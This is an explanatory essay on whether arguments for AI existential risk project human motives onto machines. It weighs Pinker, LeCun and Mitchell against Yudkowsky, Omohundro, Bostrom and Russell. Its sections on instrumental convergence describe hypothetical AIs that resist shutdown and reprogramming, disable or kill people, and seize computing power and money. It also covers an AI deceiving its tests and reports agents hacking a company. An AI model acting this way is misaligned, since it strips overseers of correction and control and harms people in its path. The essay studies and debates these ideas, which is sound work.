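# Do arguments for AI existential risk anthropomorphize machines?

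## What anthropomorphism is, and the early warnings against it

Existential risk from artificial intelligence (AI) is the possibility that AI causes human extinction or a permanent loss of human control over the future. The psychologist Steven Pinker and the computer scientists Yann LeCun and Melanie Mitchell have each argued that fear of an AI takeover rests on an elementary mistake, which is to read human motives into machines, above all the urge to dominate. The computer scientists Stephen Omohundro and Stuart Russell, the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky answer that the danger comes from the pursuit of goals in general and doesn't require human motives.

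Nick Bostrom calls a risk existential if the bad outcome would wipe out intelligent life that began on Earth, or permanently and drastically reduce its potential. AI is one of several possible causes.

"Anthropomorphism" has more than one meaning. Epley, Waytz and Cacioppo (2007), in *On seeing human*, describe it as a tendency to give the behaviour of nonhuman agents humanlike characteristics, motivations, intentions or emotions. This is not necessarily an error, since someone who says that a dog is frightened gives it an emotion and is probably right. Karlsson, in *Anthropomorphism and Mechanomorphism*, reports that scholars of human-animal relations have been trying to redefine the word along these lines, as a habit of speech that only sometimes misleads. In the dispute over AI, the word is a criticism. It means attributing human traits, feelings or motives to something that is not human,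 without independent grounds. Most of the dispute is about whether there are such grounds. If someone has evidence about how a machine works, or an argument that holds for any goal-seeking system, the charge fails, even if the conclusion makes the machine sound human.

A final goal is something an agent pursues for its own sake, while an instrumental goal is something it pursues because it helps achieve a final goal. A woman who plays the piano because she loves playing is pursuing a final goal. When she drives across town to buy sheet music, her goal is instrumental, and she would gladly skip the drive if she could. A dominance drive, the desire for power over others for its own sake that natural selection produced in some animals, is a final goal. Power-seeking is much broader and means acting to gain or keep resources, influence or freedom of action, whatever the motive, so it includes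 what a charity's fundraiser does as well as what a tyrant does.

### Three things a person might project

Someone who imagines a dangerous machine could be projecting any of the following onto it:

1. **Human feelings and a dominance drive.** The machine resents its makers, despises them or wants to rule them.
2. **A goal system centred on the self.** The machine may feel nothing, but its own survival and advantage are what it ultimately cares about.
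3. **Having goals at all.** The machine steers towards some outcome, which might have nothing to do with itself or with people.

Feelings, selfishness and goals are separate traits. A machine with no feelings could still put itself first, and a machine indifferent to its own fate could still pursue some outcome relentlessly. So a critic who shows that AI would have no drive to dominate has not yet shown that it would have no goals. Defenders of the risk arguments who say they aren't attributing resentment or selfishness to the machine still need to give some reason for thinking that it has goals.

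*Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001) gives a simple example of when there is reason to attribute a goal to a machine. An adding machine is given the number 62 and adds 5, making 67. That alone means little, since it may add 5 to everything. But if it then adds 4 to 63 and 2 to 65, an observer will suspect that it is aiming at 67, and can predict that it will add 3 to 64. On this account, the sign of goal-directed behaviour is that different actions in different circumstances lead to the same result. If the machine is then given 61 and adds 8, making 69, the observer has to stop explaining its behaviour by a goal and look at the mechanism, which may turn out to be a set of separate reflexes.

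### Predicting other minds by consulting one's own

Yudkowsky's best-known warning about anthropomorphism is in *Artificial intelligence as a positive and negative factor in global risk*, a chapter he drafted in 2006 and published in 2008. He starts with evolution. The only powerful intelligences our ancestors met were other humans, and the easy way to predict another human is to imagine what one would do in their place. This works because human minds share their complex parts. If an adaptation needs ten genes, and half the population carries each gene independently of the others, only one person in 1,024 has all ten. Selection can't build a complex adaptation from genes that so rarely occur together, so complex adaptations end up in everyone, and people everywhere feel anger, fear and disgust and show them with the same facial expressions.

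People don't notice the traits that all humans share. In the film *The Matrix*, for example, a computer program called Agent Smith is cool and impassive at first, but under strain he shows disgust with the ordinary human facial expression. In a shorter article, Yudkowsky (2006) gives an older example, the thunder god. An angry person in the sky seems a simpler explanation of lightning than the equations of electromagnetism only because we forget how much machinery it takes to be angry.

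Yudkowsky's central example comes from pulp science fiction magazines, whose covers used to show a bug-eyed alien carrying off a woman in a torn dress. The artist presumably found the woman attractive, took this for a fact about her, and never considered whether an alien would find her attractive too. Yudkowsky regards the bias as insidious because people can anthropomorphize without noticing that they are making a prediction about another mind.

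Suppose someone objects that a giant bug would prefer giant bugs. The illustrator replies that once the alien has met human women, it will realise that soft skin is nicer than a hard shell and use its advanced technology to change its own tastes. Yudkowsky calls this a "fallacy-at-one-remove". The conclusion is the same human one as before, but now it looks like the result of the alien's neutral reasoning. An alien that likes hard shells has no reason to think soft skin "nicer", or to want to like it, unless it already has something like human taste.

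This test is useful, and it applies to Yudkowsky's own side as well. Omohundro and Bostrom also start with a nonhuman mind and reason, through steps that look neutral, to a result that resembles human behaviour, the pursuit of power. Whether they commit the fallacy depends on whether any step relies on a human preference. Yudkowsky is on weaker ground when he adds that if a glance into one's own mind first suggested a belief, no later argument changes the fact that anthropomorphism caused it. He may be right about the cause, but that is a reason to check the argument for the belief, not a refutation of it.

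He also asks the reader to picture a map of all possible minds. Humans fill a tiny circle in one corner, all biological life fills a slightly larger one, and the rest is open. Two AI designs might differ from each other more than a person differs from a petunia. So we can't infer that a machine is like us just because it is intelligent. But we also can't tell from the size of the map which minds engineers will build, and they don't choose points on it at random. A machine that learned from human beings could be quite close to the human circle.

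### An experiment with God and a computer

Yudkowsky takes his evidence from psychologists who were mainly interested in religion. In *Conceptualizing a Nonnatural Entity*, Barrett and Keil (1996) studied how people picture God when they are not reciting doctrine. They played students eight stories of about a hundred words each, then asked whether particular pieces of information had been in them. In one story, a boy trapped between rocks in a river prays while God is answering another prayer elsewhere, and God soon pushes a rock aside. One test item stated that God had just finished answering the other prayer when he helped the boy. This was not in the story, so a student who remembered it that way had assumed that God does one thing at a time.

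The students got 86.2% of the plain facts right but only 38.8% of the items about God. Yet nearly all who filled in a questionnaire had agreed that God can do many things at once.

For a separate group of 15 students, Barrett and Keil replaced God with "Uncomp", a supercomputer of the year 4093. Its microscopic sensors and effectors cover every square centimetre of the Earth, and it has no central processor, doesn't move, and works in many places at once. The students made one mistake between them on a quiz about this description, then heard the stories. They got 81.5% of the plain facts right but 49.1% of the items about Uncomp, roughly what guessing would give, and some remembered Uncomp moving about.

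Yudkowsky concludes that people who consciously believe an AI is unlike a human still picture it as if it were human. The study partly supports him, but the students projected human limitations onto the computer. They imagined that it was in a single place, did one task at a time, and had hearing that a loud noise could overwhelm. Westh (2011), in *Anthropomorphism in God concepts*, notes that several of these traits belong to any physical object, so the errors need not come from thinking about minds. Barrett and Keil did not ask whether Uncomp was ambitious or resentful. The students' errors also made Uncomp seem less capable than its description, so if people think about advanced AI in the same way, they might underestimate it as easily as fear it.

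People can mostly avoid the habit when they read slowly and have a description of the unfamiliar mind at hand. In a second study, some students read the stories on paper, at their own pace, with three invented godlike beings in God's role and descriptions of these beings to consult. Their score on the critical items, adjusted for their accuracy on plain facts, was 92.5%, compared with 62.2% for students who read about God.

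### Retaliation and selfishness in 2001

Yudkowsky had already applied the warning in a 2001 text, five years before he drafted the chapter. He applied it to the same motives that critics now accuse people who worry about AI of projecting onto machines, and his test case was a punch on the nose. "Friendly AI", in the text's title, means AI that acts to benefit humans and not to harm them.

A person who is punched feels a rush of adrenaline and makes a fist. Yudkowsky argued that an AI would have no such reflex, because evolution built it over a very long time and nothing so complex appears in source code by itself. A young AI might conclude only that it should not stand in the same place next time. To decide to hit back, it would have to work out that the human intended harm, that the two were something like chess opponents, and that people are less likely to hit those who hit back. It might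 work all this out, but retaliation would then be "just another subgoal" (he wrote "supergoal" and "subgoal" for final and instrumental goals), and the AI would drop it whenever it stopped serving the goal above it.

Yudkowsky then had an imaginary opponent make essentially the illustrator's second argument, that instincts are faster than calculations, so the AI will give itself an instinct to retaliate. He replied that the instinct would save the AI about a millisecond but would also make it strike back when doing so worked against its present goals. Since the AI would judge the change by those goals, it would decline to make it.

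He made the same argument about selfishness. Natural selection acts mainly on individuals, so evolved creatures have goals centred on themselves. For minds in general, he wrote, this self-centredness is "something that's added to a mind, not something that's taken away". An AI could look after its own memory and code because they were useful, much as a person looks after a computer, without valuing them for their own sake. He attributed rebellion and resentment of the chief to our ancestors' long history of tribal politics. By 2001, then, he had argued in print against projecting human feelings or self-centredness onto AI, while also thinking that failure could destroy humanity's future.

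Yudkowsky still thought AI could be dangerous. He gave the example of a program that manages a city's traffic and needs at least 512 gigabytes of memory to model congestion. A person who removed some of that memory would be interfering with the program's goal. If reducing congestion were its only goal, the program might also start running over pedestrians to keep the cars moving, because it had no information that this was bad. The program in this example has a goal but no malice or self-love. Yudkowsky assumed the goal from the start, since his subject was AI that makes real-world plans in pursuit of goals.

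One part of the 2001 argument is weaker now than when it was written. The claim that "Instincts don't appear in source code" is persuasive if programmers write the code that does the thinking. Yudkowsky noted an exception in a footnote: a fairly stupid AI might pick up the idea of punching back from human literature. Language models learn from enormous quantities of human writing, so the footnote now seems more important than the text it qualifies. Yudkowsky didn't treat the 2001 text as final either, and in June 2006 he asked people to redirect their links from it to the draft of his new chapter.

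### The opposite mistake

Nearly two decades later, *Anthropomorphism and Mechanomorphism* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2025), an online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, also warned against mechanomorphism, by which it means thinking of AI as a "mere machine". (Karlsson, under the same title, uses the word for describing animals as mechanisms.) Yudkowsky and Soares reject both errors even when the argument is "for our side". They consider it anthropomorphic to predict that AIs will resent working without pay and take revenge, since a machine can be highly intelligent without the circuitry behind human vengefulness. Their example of mechanomorphism is the prediction that an AI will carry on with its task until everyone is dead, like a runaway lawnmower, never knowing that humans wanted something else. They argue that an AI good at predicting the world would know what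 its operators meant, and they worry that it wouldn't care. By this standard, the traffic controller of 2001, to which it had never occurred that running people over was bad, comes close to mechanomorphism.

Yudkowsky and Soares's longest example is the chess champion Garry Kasparov. In 1989 he called it ridiculous to think a machine would ever beat him, because machines would always lack intuition and imagination. In 1996 IBM's computer Deep Blue sacrificed a pawn against him, a move he found "wonderful and extremely human", and in 1997 it won their match. Kasparov, they think, expected a machine to play like a human without the inspired moves. Deep Blue found such moves by searching through enormous numbers of positions, with no love of chess and no wish to prove itself. Yudkowsky and Soares say that it had no emotions but could still behave as though it wanted to win.

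That is a modest claim about having goals. By the standard of the adding machine, Deep Blue easily counts as having one, because it met thousands of different positions with different moves that converged on checkmate. But it acted only within the game, and never tried to obtain more processors for the next one or to stop anyone from switching it off. Its defeat of Kasparov is good evidence that a machine can pursue a goal without human feelings, but no evidence that it would seek power to do so.

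## The charge that AI fears project a human urge to dominate

Deep Blue beat the world chess champion without wanting to rule anyone, and critics of takeover stories think the same could be true of far more capable machines. Pinker (2015), in *Thinking Does Not Imply Subjugating*, a short essay for the website Edge, complained that AI dystopias "project a parochial alpha-male psychology onto the concept of intelligence". The neuroscientist Anthony Zador and Yann LeCun made a very similar case in Scientific American's *Don’t Fear the Terminator* in 2019. Put together, the argument goes like this:

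1. Takeover stories assume that a sufficiently intelligent machine would want power over people.
2. In humans, that want comes from natural selection, not from intelligence.
3. AI systems did not evolve by natural selection.
4. So there is no reason to expect AI systems to want power.

Both essays start from a definition of intelligence. Pinker defines it as the ability to find new means to a goal, while Zador and LeCun define it as the ability to acquire and apply knowledge and skills in pursuit of a goal. Under both definitions, the goal has to come from somewhere else, and Pinker calls goals "extraneous" to intelligence. Some of his opponents would agree. Yudkowsky, for example, argued in 2001 that a designer would have to add selfishness to a mind.

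### Elephants, orangutans and HAL

Zador and LeCun think we link intelligence with dominance because our ancestors were primates, often violent ones, among whom clever individuals rose in rank and had more offspring. They suggest the link might seem less natural if we had descended from elephants or orangutans. Female Asian elephants live in close, cooperative groups with no clear dominance hierarchy, while males live in looser groups and often fight for dominance, because only the strongest mate. Orangutans are mostly solitary, and the females don't seek dominance, though males sometimes fight over them. Zador and LeCun conclude that dominance-seeking correlates more with testosterone than with intelligence. Pinker also blames testosterone for despots and serial killers, and asks why so few "techno-prophets" imagine AI developing "along female lines", able to solve problems but with no desire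 to dominate.

The comparison between the sexes is the most useful part of the argument. Male and female elephants presumably don't differ much in intelligence, yet they differ a lot in how they compete for rank, so something other than intelligence must explain the difference. The sample is small, and Zador and LeCun give no measurements, but one clear case of an intelligent animal without a dominance drive is enough to show that intelligence doesn't require one. It doesn't show that intelligent machines will lack the drive, and it has little bearing on power as a means to other goals, since a female elephant with no interest in rank still has to get to food and water.

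If all three premises are true, then a machine could be extremely intelligent and have no drive to dominate, contrary to much science fiction. But the conclusion as stated goes further, because it treats evolution as the only possible source of a desire for power. Someone might build that desire in on purpose, though Pinker finds this far-fetched because an evil genius would need a team of perfectly loyal and competent accomplices. A machine might also seek power as a means to another goal.

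Zador and LeCun's own examples come close to this last possibility. HAL, the ship's computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, turns on the crew, they write, "in an act of self-preservation". In such stories, they say, an intelligent computer will do whatever it must to survive, which will probably include gaining dominion over humans. Dominion here is an instrumental goal. Zador and LeCun don't dispute that a machine determined to survive might seek it, but they argue that a machine wouldn't care about surviving because it never evolved a survival instinct. Their argument assumes that only an instinct could make a machine protect itself, which Omohundro and Bostrom deny.

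Zador and LeCun also infer that AI can "serve whatever goals we set for it" and that robots will stay under our command. This doesn't follow, because a machine with no urge to dominate could still have a badly chosen goal. They cite Isaac Asimov's First Law of Robotics, which forbids a robot to harm a human being, but as Melanie Mitchell points out, Asimov's stories are about robots that misinterpret his laws.

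### Would selection make AI selfish?

Some people who worry about AI dispute the claim that it did not evolve, because they think it is evolving now. The AI researcher Dan Hendrycks argued in 2023 that natural selection will act on AI systems and make them selfish. If he is right, we would have reason to expect something like a dominance drive in AI, and the charge of anthropomorphism would fail. Boudry and Friederich's *The Selfish Machine?* examines his argument in detail.

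Natural selection can occur without DNA, as long as three conditions given by the biologist Richard Lewontin hold: individuals differ, some kinds survive and reproduce better than others, and offspring inherit the differences. Hendrycks thinks AI development meets all three. There are many systems, some do better than others, and developers reuse features of the successful ones in new ones. He argues that companies and governments under competitive pressure will pick the most effective agents, and that these will tend to be deceptive and power-seeking.

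Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development can meet Lewontin's conditions, but reply that dog breeding meets them too and has produced many meek, obedient dogs, because people killed dogs that attacked them or kept those dogs from breeding. In what they call "blind" selection, nobody chooses, so whatever helps an individual survive and reproduce spreads, and instincts for self-preservation and getting resources help almost everywhere. They think Hendrycks relies on blind selection without saying so. When a breeder chooses, the result depends on what the breeder wants. Pit bulls are aggressive because some breeders wanted aggressive dogs, and an army could likewise select for aggressive AI, so domesticated AI isn't necessarily safe.

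For AI, then, it matters who decides which systems get copied. Boudry and Friederich, writing when GPT-4 was OpenAI's main language model, observed that people decided. GPT-4 was not competing in the wild and making slightly varied copies of itself until one became GPT-5. Selfishness would be likely if AI systems "went feral", copying themselves with variations and without supervision, and competing for computing time or money over many generations. Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that such systems might strive for dominance and resist being switched off.

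Recent incidents fall well short of this. Forlini (2026) reports in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* that OpenAI's agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face on their own in July 2026. That is a serious failure of control, but an agent that gets into someone else's computers has not begun to reproduce and compete with its descendants. According to Boudry and Friederich, AI that designs its own successors would not be enough either, because it would choose them with foresight and not blindly. That is true, but it offers limited comfort, because the successors would have whatever traits the AI wanted them to have, and we would still need to know what it wanted.

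Boudry and Friederich also ask whether companies might breed selfish AI by accident as they race each other. They point out that competition hasn't made flying more dangerous. Passengers care about safety, regulators enforce it, and the security failures behind the Lockerbie bombing of 1988 helped bankrupt Pan Am. They admit that AI is harder to regulate than aircraft, because it has far more uses and its makers don't understand its inner workings well. But they note that breeders knew nothing about genes for most of history and still got roughly the animals they wanted.

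This is the least convincing part of the paper. Boudry and Friederich mention that potato breeders often ended up with poisonous plants, and they quote Darwin's remark that "Man can act only on external and visible characters". AI developers have a similar problem. If they keep the systems that behave well in tests, they are selecting for good behaviour in tests, which may not come from the motives they hoped for. An AI that understood the tests could pass them by pretending. Boudry and Friederich answer that only an already selfish AI would bother to deceive its makers, so the argument is circular. But an AI could hide any goal that its developers would otherwise remove, including an unselfish one. It would be protecting itself as a means to that goal, a possibility Boudry and Friederich set aside at the start of their paper as outside its scope. They make a good case that AI development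 today is not the kind of evolution that produces a dominance drive, but they don't try to answer whether AI might seek power for other reasons.

### Mitchell's disagreement with Pinker

In her 2019 newspaper essay *We shouldn't be scared by 'Superintelligent AI'*, Mitchell also dismisses the fear of superintelligence, but she doesn't accuse anyone of projecting a dominance drive. Her main target is Stuart Russell's example of a superintelligent climate control system that is told to return carbon dioxide to preindustrial levels and decides to do so by reducing the human population to zero. The machine in this example has no urge to dominate. Mitchell finds it implausible that a machine much smarter than any human would lack ordinary common sense.

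She argues that human intelligence is a tightly integrated system, and that emotions, desires and a sense of self can't easily be separated from the rest of it. She thinks that if anyone ever builds a generally intelligent AI, its objectives will develop along with its other qualities as it takes part in human society, rather than simply being inserted, and that common sense, values and social judgment will restrain how it pursues them.

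Mitchell's argument contradicts Pinker's, so a critic of takeover stories can't comfortably use both. If goals are extraneous to intelligence, as Pinker says, then a brilliant machine could in principle have a goal as strange as the one in Russell's example, and its intelligence would not correct that goal. If Mitchell is right that such a machine is close to impossible, then intelligence and goals are not as separate as Pinker's argument requires.

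Mitchell's argument also implies that a machine that acquired humanlike desires and a strong sense of its own autonomy might object to being controlled, as people do. She expects the full set of human traits to make AI safer, but Pinker's despots had all of them, and many must have had excellent social judgment to get as far as they did. Her reason for expecting machines to resemble us in this way is that many of our apparent mental shortcomings may be part of what makes us generally intelligent, since our intelligence evolved largely to let us live in groups. But this evidence comes from a single species, and she says she can't prove the point.

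### The argument from species

The dominance charge is strongest against arguments that draw on the history of life on Earth. In 1863, four years after Darwin published *On the Origin of Species*, the novelist Samuel Butler predicted that machines would one day hold supremacy over the world, and that man would be to the machine what the horse and the dog are to man. Boudry and Friederich say that many early predictions of this kind relied on an outdated picture of evolution as a climb towards perfection, with machines as the next step up.

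A more modern version is that intelligent species naturally wipe out or subjugate less intelligent ones, so machines will do the same to us. People and their livestock now make up more than 96% of the total mass of mammals, and Boudry and Friederich attribute human dominance to intelligence. But this is only one species, and its wants came from natural selection. Its history shows what intelligence allows a species with such wants to do. Elephants are intelligent too, and they have not set out to exterminate less intelligent animals. Anyone who predicts machines' behavior directly from the human record is assuming that machines will want what we want, which is the mistake Pinker describes.

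Russell's "gorilla problem" sounds similar but is a weaker claim. The fate of gorillas now depends on humans, and Russell asks whether humans could keep their supremacy and autonomy in a world with much more intelligent machines. He is asking about ability and attributes no motive to the machines. Most people who have harmed gorillas did so for farmland or meat, not out of hostility or a wish to rule them. The charge of projecting a dominance drive therefore doesn't apply to Russell's version. But the gorilla problem alone gives no reason to think that a machine would want anything that would deprive us of our land or our lives.

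### Where a belief comes from

When Pinker finds it "telling" that techno-prophets don't imagine a female AI, he is offering a theory about the prophets. It may be a good one, and perhaps ambitious men do find stories about ambitious machines especially gripping. But if a man fears his boiler because he saw one explode in a film, his boiler might still have a faulty valve, and the way to find out is to look at the valve. Similarly, a survey showing that the people who anthropomorphize AI most also fear it most would help to explain the fear, but it wouldn't show whether AI is dangerous.

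Both sides can also offer explanations of this kind. LeCun told Forlini that people in AI labs who belong to effective altruism, a philosophical movement much concerned with AI risk, suffer from "paranoia". One could reply that LeCun runs an AI company and has his own reasons to find the technology safe. Neither remark is evidence of what an AI would do.

### What the critics say now

Pinker has repeated the charge over the years. In a 2022 exchange with the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, he mocked the idea that an intelligent tool would develop an "alpha-male lust for domination". Commenters on *Scott Aaronson and Steven Pinker debate AI scaling* complained that he had not addressed the argument that power is useful for almost any goal.

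In September 2026 the blogger Scott Alexander, who thinks there is a substantial chance that AI will wipe out humanity, challenged Pinker to a public debate. Pinker declined in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander* (2026), but stood by his view that most doom scenarios are "preposterous". His example was the paperclip maximiser, an imaginary AI that uses our bodies as raw material. Pinker thinks these fears come from alpha-male psychology, but the paperclip maximiser's goal is to make paperclips, not to rule anyone, so he needs a different objection to it.

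Pinker has other arguments, and the first that Alexander took from his letter is about how to think of intelligence. Pinker thinks people who predict doom treat it as a single quantity that one can extrapolate from animals to humans and on to an all-knowing machine, whereas any real system is good at some problems and bad at others. In *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, Alexander (2026) replied that he only needs the common-sense claim that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3, and that at some point the trend will pass the human level. Events have favoured Alexander on the pace of progress. In 2015 Pinker called progress in AI "hype-defyingly slow" and expected plenty of time to add safeguards. In 2022, he and Alexander were still arguing over whether larger models would get past such failures as being unable to add one trophy to two. According to Alexander, an internal OpenAI model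 has since solved Navier–Stokes, a famous problem about the motion of fluids. But Pinker's point about motives never depended on AI's capabilities staying limited.

Pinker's long answer in November, *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (2026), opens with the ending of "AI 2027", a forecast that Alexander co-wrote. In this scenario an AI covers the prairies and icecaps with factories and solar panels, then kills nearly everyone with biological weapons because people have become "too much of an impediment". Whether or not the scenario is absurd, as Pinker thinks, its AI kills people because they are in the way, not because it hates them or wants them to submit. The forecast does need to explain why the AI wants so many factories. Motive was still at issue a few days later, when the first topic listed on the page for *AI Doomsday Predictions Don't Add Up* (Shermer, 2026), a podcast interview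 with Pinker, was whether greater intelligence comes with a desire for power.

LeCun is still unworried, but his recent arguments are mostly about ability and engineering. In Seoul in October 2026 he called an AI takeover science fiction. According to a Korean news report (Park, 2026), he argued that present AI is not smart enough to control humanity and that progress is too gradual for an all-powerful AI to appear suddenly. He blames the Hugging Face incident on badly designed sandboxes, the sealed-off environments in which developers run AI agents. "Those agents are doing exactly what they've been asked to do," he told Forlini. If he is right, an AI can break into another company's systems simply by carrying out a task, without any desire for power, which is close to what his opponents have been saying.

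LeCun doesn't think goals are a human trait we wrongly project onto machines, either. In February 2026 he publicly disagreed with Yoshua Bengio, his fellow 2018 Turing Award winner, who has argued that advanced AI should be more like a predictive model. LeCun replied that no system can do anything useful without an objective (reproduced in the blog post *AI Development As Acceleration Stresses Institutional Wisdom*, 2026). AI *should* have goals, he wrote, and engineers should build it so that it can only fulfil the goals we give it, within safety limits. He was already calling this approach "objective-driven AI" in a Harvard lecture, *Objective-Driven AI* (2024).

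In the same reply he called large language models "intrinsically unsafe" because they have no objectives and "merely emulate the humans who produced the text". This is hard to reconcile with the argument he and Zador made in 2019, that AI would lack our drives because it had not gone through our evolution. A system that emulates people could pick up something like those drives from their writing. Yudkowsky had noted this exception in 2001.

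## Whether power-seeking follows without human motives

Deep Blue never tried to stop anyone from switching it off, but Stephen Omohundro argues in *The Basic AI Drives* (2007) that a chess machine with more freedom to act would have good reason to. His main example is a robot whose only goal is to win at chess.

### The chess robot

Omohundro defines an intelligent system as one that takes the actions most likely to accomplish its goal. He says in his *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), a transcript of his Memphis presentation, that neither the goal nor the type of program matters.

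Suppose the robot scores every possible future by the number of games it wins there, and always takes the action with the best expected score. Economists call such a scoring rule a utility function. Omohundro (2013) argues in *Rational agents have universal drives* that this robot has a reason to prevent anyone from unplugging it, because it wins no games while it is off, so any future in which it is unplugged scores very low. By the same reasoning, if the roboticist keeps trying to unplug it, the robot has a reason to kill the roboticist, because nothing in its utility function counts against murder.

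Suppose someone wants to reprogram the robot to play checkers as well. It would then play less chess, and because it evaluates the change by its current goal, it has a reason to resist. (Yudkowsky had reasoned the same way in 2001, when he argued that an AI would decline to give itself an instinct for retaliation.) The robot would also play better with more computing power and with money for chess books and tutors, so it has a reason to get both. Its goal doesn't rule out breaking into computers or robbing banks to get them.

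None of these steps involves fear of death, greed or ambition. Omohundro (2016), in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, lists "anthropomorphizing" among the objections he has heard, and replies that the logic applies to anything that tries to accomplish something, including companies, insect hives and bacteria. When he writes that the robot would behave like a "paranoid human sociopath fixated on chess", he is describing how it would look from outside. He calls these tendencies drives because they will be present "unless explicitly counteracted", and he recommends counteracting them with cooperative goals and laws.

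The argument assumes that the robot understands it has a plug and that its goal concerns games in the real world. A program whose only options are chess moves can't do anything to avoid being unplugged. Omohundro thinks that capable systems will become more like his robot as they improve themselves, because inconsistent preferences are wasteful. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will drive in circles and burn fuel for nothing. But a program can have perfectly consistent preferences that concern only the position on the board, so consistency alone doesn't make a machine try to stay plugged in.

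### Bostrom's two theses

In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) stated the idea more carefully, beginning with a section on avoiding anthropomorphism. He writes that the philosopher Hannah Arendt and the comedian Benny Hill seem very different to us, but are very similar compared with the full range of possible minds. He repeats Yudkowsky's story of the alien on the magazine cover and adds that an AI could be even less human than an alien. The alien presumably evolved, so it would probably care about food, injury and offspring, whereas an AI might care only about counting the grains of sand on Boracay.

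Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is that an agent's intelligence puts almost no limit, in principle, on what its final goal could be, so a brilliant machine could have a trivial goal or a monstrous one. His instrumental convergence thesis is that several things would make an agent more likely to achieve its goal across a wide range of final goals and situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. He lists survival, keeping one's present final goals, greater intelligence, better technology and more resources.

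Bostrom dislikes Omohundro's word "drive" because it suggests a felt urge that willpower might sometimes resist. People file tax returns to avoid trouble that would get in the way of other things they want, but we wouldn't normally say they have a drive to do it.

Pinker and LeCun accept something close to orthogonality. In his 2019 chapter *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas*, Pinker writes, "Being smart is not the same as wanting something." LeCun expects engineers to choose the objectives of intelligent machines, which they couldn't do if intelligence came with objectives of its own. Pinker and LeCun dispute convergence and whether engineers would choose badly.

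Mitchell rejects orthogonality because she expects a machine much smarter than us to have common sense and values that restrain it. Bostrom can partly answer her with his definition of intelligence, which is "skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning in general". He allows that a fully *rational* agent might also have to be moral, but a machine that is intelligent in his sense could correctly predict that people would hate its plan and still carry it out.

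But we can't infer from a definition which machines people will build. Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is about what is possible, and Mitchell could be right that every machine with humanlike intelligence will in practice acquire humanlike values. Bostrom thought it would probably be easier to build a superintelligence that only calculates the digits of pi than one that values human welfare, but that is a guess about engineering, which the orthogonality thesis doesn't support.

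### The coffee robot

Stuart Russell's version of the argument is simple enough to work out with numbers. A robot gets a reward of 1 if it delivers a cup of coffee and 0 if it doesn't. There is a 10% chance that a person will switch it off on the way. The robot has a button that disables this person, and pressing it doesn't reduce the reward.

- If the robot doesn't press the button, its expected reward is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9.
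- If it presses, its expected reward is 1.

A robot that maximises expected reward presses the button, even though its calculation includes no term for fear, hatred or love of power. It would press the button even if the chance of a switch-off were one in a million, because 0.999999 is less than 1.

The designers can change the result by adding a penalty, *d*, for pressing the button. Pressing is now worth 1 − *d*, so the robot presses only if *d* is below 0.1. But the penalty has to grow with the reward for the task. If the delivery is worth 100, not pressing is worth 90, and any penalty below 10 is too small. The penalty also applies only to the button. If the robot can lock the kitchen door without penalty, it can keep the person out and collect the whole reward. The designers would have to penalize every way of preventing a switch-off, including ways they hadn't thought of.

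### LeCun, Zador and Russell argue it out

Russell described this robot in September 2019, in comments on a Facebook post where LeCun shared the essay he wrote with Zador. *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* reproduces the exchange. Russell called the result "a simple mathematical observation". LeCun replied that he understood it, but that it mattered only in a fantasy world where people were clever enough to build superintelligent machines and "ridiculously stupid" enough to give them such objectives without safeguards.

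He pointed out that the robot has no more reason to stay on once the coffee has arrived. This is true of the robot in the calculation, but by then it has already disabled a person. With other limited goals, the motive may not end when the task does. Bostrom imagines an agent that has to make just 32 paperclips. After making them, it could keep gathering resources to recheck its count, since each check makes success slightly more certain. It would stop only if checking had some drawback.

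LeCun's main answer was to put safeguard terms in the objective. He said that cars without brakes would kill people, but nobody is stupid enough to leave out the brakes. Russell agreed that a different objective gives a different result, but he doubted that anyone could write down everything that matters in advance. As evidence, he cited LeCun's remark that Facebook, where LeCun worked, had stopped maximising clicks several years earlier. Russell asked why it had stopped, if not because it had given a system that reached billions of people the wrong objective. LeCun saw nothing remarkable in this, because the company had noticed bad side effects and corrected them, as societies do when they change their laws.

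Russell and LeCun both have a point, since competent people chose a bad objective and then replaced it. But Facebook's software could neither anticipate nor resist the change. LeCun expects machines to be easier to correct than people because engineers can rewrite a machine's objective directly, but Omohundro's chess robot has a reason to prevent such a rewrite. Russell would rather build machines that are uncertain about what people want and that leave alone any part of the world whose value is unclear to them.

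LeCun also argued that instrumental goals are much weaker than built-in ones, because otherwise orangutans would try to dominate each other. In the calculation, however, an instrumental goal is as strong as the loss the agent expects without it. Pressing the button is worth 0.1 to the robot because it would otherwise lose that much coffee on average. Similarly, people who hate chemotherapy will go through months of it to stay alive. Orangutans are solitary, so they may have little to gain from dominating each other.

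Zador questioned whether disabling humans would be the robot's best option. People might retaliate or build well-armed "protector robots", and an all-powerful robot could put a force field around its off switch instead. Russell called the protector robots "frankly terrifying" and pointed out that a robot nobody can switch off is one of the things he wants to avoid. Zador's objection is still a good one against stories of extermination, because the calculation gives the robot a reason to prevent the switch-off with the least effort and risk, and killing people may take a lot of both. LeCun similarly expected that a specialised defensive machine would always beat a rogue general one with similar computing power. Bengio, summing up the debate, took Russell's worry to be that defensive machines would carry weapons and could also have badly chosen objectives.

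Bengio thought the central question was whether engineers can give machines the right goals. He suggested that LeCun and Zador might be satisfied with a 99.9% chance of success, while Russell was not, given the stakes. LeCun came close to this view. He thought everyone might agree that nobody can foresee all the effects of an objective, so objectives must be changeable. The remaining dispute was over the risk of building a very powerful system with a bad objective that people could no longer change. That risk does not depend on the machine having anything like testosterone. The philosopher Elliott Thornley, who works on how to keep capable agents easy to turn off, also sees this as more an engineering problem than a philosophical one.

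### Would a machine like this be stupid?

Pinker has a different reason for not worrying about badly chosen goals. In his 2019 chapter he considers an AI that is told to maintain the water level behind a dam and floods a town to do it. He thinks such stories require designers who are brilliant enough to build an all-powerful machine but foolish enough to put it in charge without testing it. They also require a machine that can rearrange matter but misunderstands its instructions. He writes that the ability to choose the action that best satisfies conflicting goals is not an extra feature engineers might forget to add, because "it *is* intelligence".

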